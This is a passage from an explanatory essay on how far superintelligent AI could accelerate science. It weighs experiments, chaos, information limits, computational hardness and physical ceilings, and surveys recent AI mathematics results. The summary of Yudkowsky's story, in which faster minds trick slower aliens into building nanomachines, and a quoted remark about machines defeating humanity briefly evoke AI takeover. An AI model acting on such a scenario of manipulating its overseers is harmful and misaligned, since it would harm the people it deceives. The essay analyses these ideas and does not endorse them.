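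Real examples support the claims about observation, simulation and experiments, but they do not show how large the gains could be, and the conclusion depends on that. Suppose a drug needs six rounds of animal tests, each lasting three months and each designed using the results of the last. The project would take at least 18 months even if all the thinking were instant. "Very quickly" is therefore an assumption until someone estimates how many such rounds a particular technology needs.

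### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, wrote the best-known defence of the idea that a better thinker could learn far more from each observation. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. Each change carries one bit, and the changes stop after about a month and a half, when some 4.2 million bits have arrived. The bits form a single picture from another universe, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next picture arrives.

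The scientists arrive at two main theories from the first picture. One is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories. The third picture shows how the objects' motion is changing, which requires a major correction to the physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

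Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. The third frame matters because two positions give only a speed, while three give an acceleration.

Yudkowsky expects only that the machine would consider relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps behind Newton's theory, not that it would know relativity is true. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), the blogger titotal points out that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down and is much easier to compute. For an apple, the two theories also give predictions so close that no webcam could detect the difference. The film would therefore give the machine no reason to prefer relativity. Einstein had better evidence from a small drift in Mercury's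 orbit, which astronomers had found through many years of measurement.

Later in the story, the humans read the aliens' physics papers, work out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins folds, and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that grow into tiny machines. This takes three days of alien time but half a billion years of human time, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The story coherently pictures what extreme speed might allow, but it is not evidence that real scientists would succeed, because Yudkowsky decided how the research would turn out. His scientists also needed a whole planet's effort for ten years for each half-megabyte picture.

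### Limits on the speed of inference

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, distinguishes what follows from some data in principle from what a thinker could work out in a reasonable time. If someone has three siblings and reveals only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third, because the data do not contain it. In other cases the data contain the answer, but finding it takes too much work. For example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a set of cities, but 20 cities already allow about 60 million billion different round trips.

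The route problem also shows the limits of this reply. Checking every route through a few hundred cities is infeasible, but mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through tens of thousands by ruling out most routes without examining them. A problem can look impossible until someone finds a cleverer method. The author admits that nobody has shown that discovering gravity is hard in the same way.

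The author mainly argues that every inference builds on earlier ones. Nobody can learn to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply, and a thinker who seems to skip a step must have got the missing knowledge from somewhere. The author therefore concludes that superintelligence is possible, but not one that knows nothing about the world.

In the comments, one reader objected that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, quickly learned to play chess and Go better than any person, given only the rules. When another reader raised Go, the author replied that playing millions of games counts as a great deal of processing. The author mostly accepted another reader's point that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so a fast learner might not need much built-in knowledge.

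The reply is a stronger objection to the apple story than to the claim about discovery. A machine trained on human science would already start with relativity, and it would need new observations only for questions that existing data cannot answer.

### Whether thought can replace trials

AlphaZero could learn without watching human games because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator. Engineers can also train robots partly in simulation because they understand the mechanics well. In other fields, simulation can replace experiments, but usually only after many earlier experiments have provided the necessary knowledge. Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, notes that AI became good at short-term weather forecasting only after more than 50 years of work on simulators and ways to combine them with sensor data. His *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) estimates that the data behind AlphaFold,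 which predicts protein shapes, took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to produce.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the remaining experiments in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity might not invent things a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect it to wait much less than most people assume. It might find the answer in old data, think of a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

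One of their examples compares software with space probes. Changing a program is cheap, so engineers often produce software that does not quite work and then fix what breaks. Launching a probe is very expensive, so engineers work hard to get it right the first time. They also give it general-purpose instruments, which they can direct from Earth if they think of a new experiment after launch.

The comparison shows that thought can replace some trials. People plan more and test less when tests are expensive, and many space probes work on their first flight. But probe designers rely on physics and materials that earlier engineers tested thoroughly, and they shake, heat and freeze the hardware on the ground before launch. Planning can still miss simple mistakes. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

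Space agencies also launch probes because nobody can work out what a distant moon is made of just by thinking. So the comparison supports the idea of needing fewer trials of a device that relies on well-understood physics, but not fewer observations of something unknown. A new cancer drug is like the distant moon, because nobody knows in advance all the ways it will affect the body.

Einstein is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. General relativity explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists could accept it before the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested its prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives the wait for that test as eight years, but Einstein published the finished theory in late 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In 1911 he had predicted half the correct bending, and he later corrected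 the figure through theory alone. But in fundamental physics a few equations cover an enormous range of cases, and biology has few equations like that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods. The researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. People can therefore remove a bottleneck during a project, although the Human Genome Project still took 13 years.

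The supplement illustrates the effect of waiting with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make it more than three times as fast. Duraisamy applies the same reasoning to science with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

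speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI could accelerate 90% of the work in pure mathematics, it could speed up the field at most tenfold. If it could accelerate 30% of the work in commercial aviation, where companies must still build prototypes and satisfy regulators, the limit would be about 1.4 times. These shares are guesses, and could change if AI found ways to shorten the slow steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

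Kelly applies his charge of "thinkism" to fusion as well as to the ageing of cells. He argues that no AI could achieve working fusion in a day by studying the records of past nuclear experiments. Real experiments produce contradictory data, and researchers need further experiments to find the right hypothesis. This is a strong argument against invention by thought alone. But Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that some experiments are necessary, so they disagree with Kelly about how many. Neither side estimates the number for any technology.

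### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

Sometimes a discovery is delayed because nobody has thought of it. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, comes from an immune system in bacteria that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used for gene editing in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses this case to argue that biology would advance much faster with more talented researchers.

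He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and exists in millions of copies. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving ability and sets aside the debate over whether it is a single thing.

Amodei rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks instead about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, research that lacks some other necessary input gains little from more intelligence. He lists five factors that could limit progress:

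- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments delay technologies that already work.
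- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing can travel faster than light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, tests on cells could replace slow animal experiments.

In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, drives more than half of progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His reasons are that a few scientists make many of these discoveries, that several could have been made years earlier, and that many do not depend on one another. Successful scientists also attract better colleagues and more funding, however, which weakens the first reason.

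He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are speed-ups of roughly a hundred times, so he is not proposing a maximum speed. He thinks some experiments and hardware need several attempts, each taking a fixed time, and that these would use up most of a single year. Over ten years, many projects could make their attempts at the same time.

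Amodei has not withdrawn the biology forecast. He told the health news outlet STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. This is consistent with his essay, in which the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that in August he repeated the tenfold figure and said he expected early signs of progress within months.

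He has since made a bolder claim. In a November 2026 video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. The decade in his new prediction also seems to start now, whether or not powerful AI has arrived.

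In NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, rejects such forecasts. He said that none of the roughly 50 AI companies evaluated, across 10,000 compounds, had independently produced a working drug. This is evidence about current systems, not the much more capable ones in Amodei's essay. The length of trials is a more serious problem, because developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years.

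Amodei argues in the essay that very effective drugs need less testing, and he points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. But people catch COVID within weeks or months of joining a trial, whereas researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's may have to wait years to see who develops it. Amodei similarly acknowledges that even if AI found a way to double the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know by then that it worked.

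### Epoch's method for studying one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI criticised forecasters for studying how capable AI will become while rarely asking how hard particular technologies are to build. A nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it. Epoch proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
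2. State what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what physical tools they have.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

This adds assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering, the practice of working out whether known physics allows a future machine and how engineers might build it. Epoch cites early work on rockets and satellites as examples of the practice succeeding, but admits that it chose favourable cases.

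Because people can't predict what a superintelligence would think of, Epoch suggests first asking what a billion AI systems that merely match the best human experts could build. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. The method is less useful when they couldn't build it, because smarter systems might find a route that the analyst missed.

### Binder's self-expanding solar power

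Epoch knows of only one public example of this kind of work, an analysis of solar power by Damon Binder, a physics-trained researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), Binder asks how quickly an energy system could produce enough energy to build a copy of itself. He assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering advances, but no molecular nanotechnology.

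Binder's main measure is the energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. Today's large solar installations take about a year because manufacturers design them to last for decades. Binder's panel only has to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines roll out across the ground and fix with steel staples.

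Each square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day, so the film alone generates the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days. Binder then adds cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. The complete system takes 0.90 MJ to make for every watt it delivers. One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the system generates the energy used to make it in about 10.4 days.

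If all the energy goes into building more of the system, capacity can double in about 7 days. This is shorter than the payback time because new panels start powering the production of further panels straight away. Including other costs makes the doubling time longer:

| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the system | 7 days |
| The same, plus production delays | 9 days |
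| Energy to make the system and the factories that build it | 13 days |
| System, factories and production delays | 16 days |

Binder's four designs vary in transmission distance and use of batteries. When he includes factories and production delays, their minimum doubling times are 9 to 23 days. Adding a 12-day transport delay at every stage of the supply chain raises the range only to about ten days to a month.

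Some parts of the design are unproven. Manufacturers do not yet make the light-absorbing layers at scale, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year (8,760 hours). The design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings from the world's present power use. Binder thinks that seawater could supply the iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium.

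The doubling times also apply only to energy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need longer supply chains, and Binder says these could limit growth more than energy does. By his figures, with today's technology and robots doing all the work, the whole economy could double in about seven months at best, and free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year without further breakthroughs. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

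Binder's analysis makes it harder to argue that energy would prevent very rapid industrial growth. It does not estimate how long AI systems would need to invent the panels and batteries, because it assumes that decades of engineering have already happened. Some of that engineering would involve waiting for test results. For example, the direct way to find out whether a plastic panel lasts a year outdoors is to leave it there for a year. Engineers can speed up the test with extra heat, moisture and light, but they would first need evidence that accelerated tests predict how a new material ages.

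## Limits on discovery from mathematics, computation and physics

Some obstacles to discovery would apply to any mind, however intelligent. They limit how well anyone can predict chaotic systems, what evidence can show, what a computer can work out in a useful time, and what physical devices can do. Present technology is very close to some of these limits and extremely far from others.

### Prediction and chaos

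In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew where everything in the universe was and what forces were acting on it. He wrote that for such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", including the future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain why even a mind with unlimited computing power could not predict the future with certainty. Every measurement contains some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Better instruments can reduce the measurement error, but quantum physics prevents anyone from eliminating it.

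If errors double at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for a time t:

t = T × log₂(E/e)

Here T is the doubling time, e is the error in the first measurement, and E is the largest error the user can tolerate. Measuring ten times more precisely adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times to the forecast, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 3.3 days, a thousand times by about 10 days, and a million times by about 20 days.

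Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but climate records show how often it rains there in that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably. They note that single neurons can behave chaotically, and they think some human behaviour is probably impossible to predict. It is still not known whether the brain as a whole is chaotic.

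### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The formula allows a forecast of any length, given enough precision. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than that, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose errors take four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, two days to reach medium-sized systems from the next size down, one day for the step before that, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds eight days, so no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast beyond that. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

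The real limit on weather forecasts seems to be about two weeks. A 2019 study described in Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* found that mid-latitude forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days and that new technology might add four or five more. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model with starting errors ranging from today's typical size down to a thousandth of it. Forecasts lengthened steadily as the errors shrank to a tenth, as the formula implies. Further reductions helped less and less, and forecasts never lasted longer than about 12 or 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept, and every run started from the weather on the same day in June 2021.

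AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of past weather, have already improved forecasts. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, their errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. For rain and snow, they can forecast between half a day and one day further ahead with the same accuracy.

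Researchers disagree about whether AI models also show that the two-week limit is wrong. Selz and Craig tested six of them with tiny starting errors. Some behaved as if the weather were predictable indefinitely. Others showed a limit, but only because of numerical noise, which in two models disappeared on a different type of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that none of the six reproduces how small errors grow in real storms and clouds. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar fault in four recent models, which spread errors to larger scales but miss the rapid early growth of very small ones.

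Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, think the AI models may be right and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to make forecasts from GraphCast, an AI model, match the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

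However, they chose the starting conditions with hindsight, which no forecaster has. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's faults, because the same starting conditions cut the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The result would be much stronger if someone could find such conditions in advance.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for why AI weather models are accurate but lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather but not how quickly errors in them grow. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. Small errors grow more realistically in the one-hour version, but its forecasts are useful for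 only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The one-hour version also reuses its own output 24 times as often, so some of the loss may come from accumulated model errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a close match to today's weather, and neural networks have since provided a better one. An apparent limit on prediction can therefore be a limit of one technique. The two-week limit has firmer support because it appears in simulations of the atmosphere itself. If it is right, even a superintelligence could add only a few days to today's forecasts of daily weather.

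### What evidence can establish

One bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so finding the right one among N takes log₂(N) bits. Eight possibilities take 3 bits, a thousand take about 10, and a million take about 20.

Suppose biologists know that exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease. If they test one gene at a time, they need about 500 tests on average. If they could switch off any group of genes together, they could test half of the remaining candidates each time and finish in ten tests. No intelligence could guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

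A better experimenter could therefore be 50 times faster here without breaking any limit. The gain comes from choosing tests whose results are hard to guess. A yes-or-no test gives one bit of information if both results are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits on average if the chance of a "yes" is one in a thousand. In practice, switching off 500 genes at once would probably kill the cell, and noisy results would mean repeating tests.

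Nobody can say how far science as a whole is from this limit, because real hypotheses rarely form a complete list with known probabilities. But the total amount of data is often not the problem. A human genome contains about 6 billion bits, most of them irrelevant to any question that only requires picking one gene out of 20,000, which takes about 14 bits. Real thinkers also work out much less than their data imply, as *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues, so existing data may support many discoveries that nobody has made.

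More data of the same kind cannot help, though, when two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, as Newton's and Einstein's theories nearly do for a falling apple. This often happens with cause and effect. Suppose doctors examine 1,000 people for a stomach bacterium and for inflammation of the stomach:

| | Inflammation | No inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 400 | 100 |
| No bacterium | 100 | 400 |

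Perhaps the bacterium causes inflammation. Half of people carry it, and it raises their risk of inflammation from 20% to 80%. Or perhaps inflammation lets the bacterium grow. Half of people have inflammation, and it raises their chance of carrying the bacterium from 20% to 80%. Both hypotheses predict exactly this table, and they would still make the same predictions if the doctors examined a million people, so the survey provides no evidence about which is right.

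An intervention would distinguish the two hypotheses. If doctors gave everyone an antibiotic that killed the bacterium, inflammation would fall from 50% of people to 20% under the first hypothesis and stay at 50% under the second. There was a real dispute like this in the 1980s, when many doctors doubted that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* caused stomach disease. The Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984 and developed inflammation. Later trials found that killing it kept most patients' ulcers from returning.

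Sometimes a different kind of existing data is enough. For example, medical records might show that people usually catch the bacterium years before they develop inflammation. A superintelligence could search the world's records for such clues before anyone started a trial. If there were none, someone would have to make a new observation or do an experiment. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" is therefore provably right in such cases, but it doesn't follow that many experiments are necessary, since one good trial would settle the question in this example.

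### Problems that are too hard to compute

Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Some tasks are impossible for any computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, are more common in practice. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that any method guaranteed to solve every case of such a problem becomes impossibly slow as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

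The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the system could match its own intelligence simply by copying itself, and that it could also use more computers than the team had.

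Gwern argues more broadly that proofs of hardness usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst possible case, which people rarely need. By 2007, computers had solved the route problem exactly for up to 85,900 cities and had found a route through 1.9 million places that was at most 0.05% longer than the best one, so even a superintelligence could hardly improve on it. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well without solving every possible case, although Naam also gave protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty.

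Engineers can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern cites a suggestion attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people should predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A farmer with a greenhouse has less need for a three-week weather forecast.

Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, while the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, was 2882. This difference implies that the program would win about 94% of games, ignoring draws, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better shortcuts than the ones evolution gave people, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

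But an approximate answer is sometimes useless. A password that is 99% right does not work, and encryption depends on problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones. In chemistry, an error of 0.05% in the total energy of a water molecule is about 24 kilocalories per mole, roughly five times the strength of the bond between two water molecules. Chemists can still get useful results because many errors cancel when they compare similar molecules.

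*10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI can do, which goes further than the evidence above allows. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues nearly the opposite, that computational hardness is a better basis for judging AI than vague ideas of intelligence. Hardness could be a better basis if someone worked out how hard a particular discovery was and how accurate the answer had to be, but for most problems nobody knows how close present methods are to the best possible ones.

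### Physical ceilings

Physics also limits the machines that would do the thinking. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 27°C, or 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second on 700 watts, so each one takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Even if every calculation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. In theory, reversible computers could use less energy than Landauer's minimum by not erasing bits, though nobody has built a practical one.

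Nothing can carry a signal faster than light, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message to the opposite side of the Earth and back therefore takes at least 0.13 seconds. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, this would feel like a day and a half. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a probe would need at least 8.4 years to get there and report back. At its present speed of about 17 kilometres a second, the spacecraft Voyager 1 would take about 74,000 years to cover the distance to that star.

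Some ordinary machines are much closer to their limits. A heat engine, such as a gas turbine, turns heat into useful work. It can convert at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat, where T_cold is the temperature of its surroundings and T_hot that of its heat source, again in kelvins. For gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 1 − 300/1,873, or 84%. The best gas-fired power stations already reach about 64%.

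| Quantity | Physical limit | Present technology | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per calculation that erases 1,000 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules | About 240,000 times |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 300,000 km/s | 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | About 18,000 times |
| Efficiency of a heat engine at 1,600°C | 84% | 64% | About 1.3 times |

A hotter engine would have a higher maximum efficiency, but even 100% efficiency would be only about 1.6 times today's best. A device that is not a heat engine, such as a fuel cell, avoids the limit on heat engines but is subject to others.

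### Why a ceiling does not set the speed

Discovery therefore cannot be unlimited. No inventor can get more work from an engine than physics allows, and no reasoner can extract an answer from data that do not contain it. But few people who forecast dramatic progress claim that discovery is unlimited. Bostrom's version of the claim covers only physically possible technologies. Gwern points out that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require intelligence to increase forever, only to end up well above the human level.

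These limits also apply to people. Any discoveries that human researchers would make by 2126 without AI must be possible, so no law of mathematics or physics prevents an AI system from making them too. Whether it could make them by 2036, as the "century in a decade" forecast implies, depends on how long the work takes.

Only a limit on speed could rule out very rapid discovery. The speed of light is one such limit, but on Earth it delays a message by only a fraction of a second. The time that experiments take is a stronger objection than any of the physical limits, because an observation that separates two hypotheses may take minutes in a computer experiment but years in a clinical trial.

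## What AI systems have discovered so far

AI developers have announced many discoveries over the past few years. Checking a discovery can take from a few seconds to several years, depending on the field, and the checking time largely determines how much that field gains from faster thinking.

| Type of result | How people check it | Usual time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical object, such as a faster algorithm | Run a program that scores it | Seconds to hours |
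| Proof in a computer-readable language | Run a proof checker | Minutes to hours |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Ask experts to read it | Months or years |
| Protein structure | Measure the protein with X-rays or an electron microscope | Weeks to years |
| New crystal | Make a sample and measure its structure | Days to months |
| Drug | Compare patients who take it with patients who do not | Years |

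With a quick automatic check, outsiders can see whether a result is right, and an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work.

### Mathematical objects that a program can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, depends on checks of this kind. A language model suggests changes to a computer program, a second program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve is mainly for constructing mathematical objects with good numerical properties and is not a general solver.

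AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers), including matrices of complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. The saving grows with size, because a computer can split a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block again, and save one multiplication in 49 at every level. A matrix with a million rows has about ten levels, so the new method takes about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

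According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Anyone can confirm such a method by multiplying out the algebra. Other results need more human work. For example, *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes experts checking AlphaEvolve's numbers and filling in missing arguments.

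Faster search shortened the whole process of discovery here, because a method that passes the check already works. The practical gain can still be small. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Solving most open problems in mathematics requires proving a general statement, so no program can score partial attempts. Many early claims that AI had solved such problems involved questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never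 happened*. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

A much stronger result followed in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom regards the solutions to this and two other well-studied problems as a turning point. But he points out that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were simple modifications of known techniques.

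Announcements like these are hard to interpret because companies publicise successes and rarely disclose failures, costs or human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Every AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none.

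The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirmed that each proof addressed the exact conjecture, made no extra assumptions and passed Lean's checks from scratch, so the results don't depend on a referee's judgement. But they may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the background theorems.

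The score also reflects Bloom's deliberate choice of hard problems. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published. Expert referees passed at least one AI answer on seven of them.

The results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. They did not follow the test's rules, so they can't be compared directly with Astra's two solutions.

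### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, which may each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

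The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems. This is only a rough guide to the success rate, because a family need not correspond to one problem and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Some of the claims would be historic if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the Riemann result would get an instant Fields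 Medal. Outside mathematicians had not confirmed either claim when the papers were released.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Readers have to rely on the written arguments for the other results.

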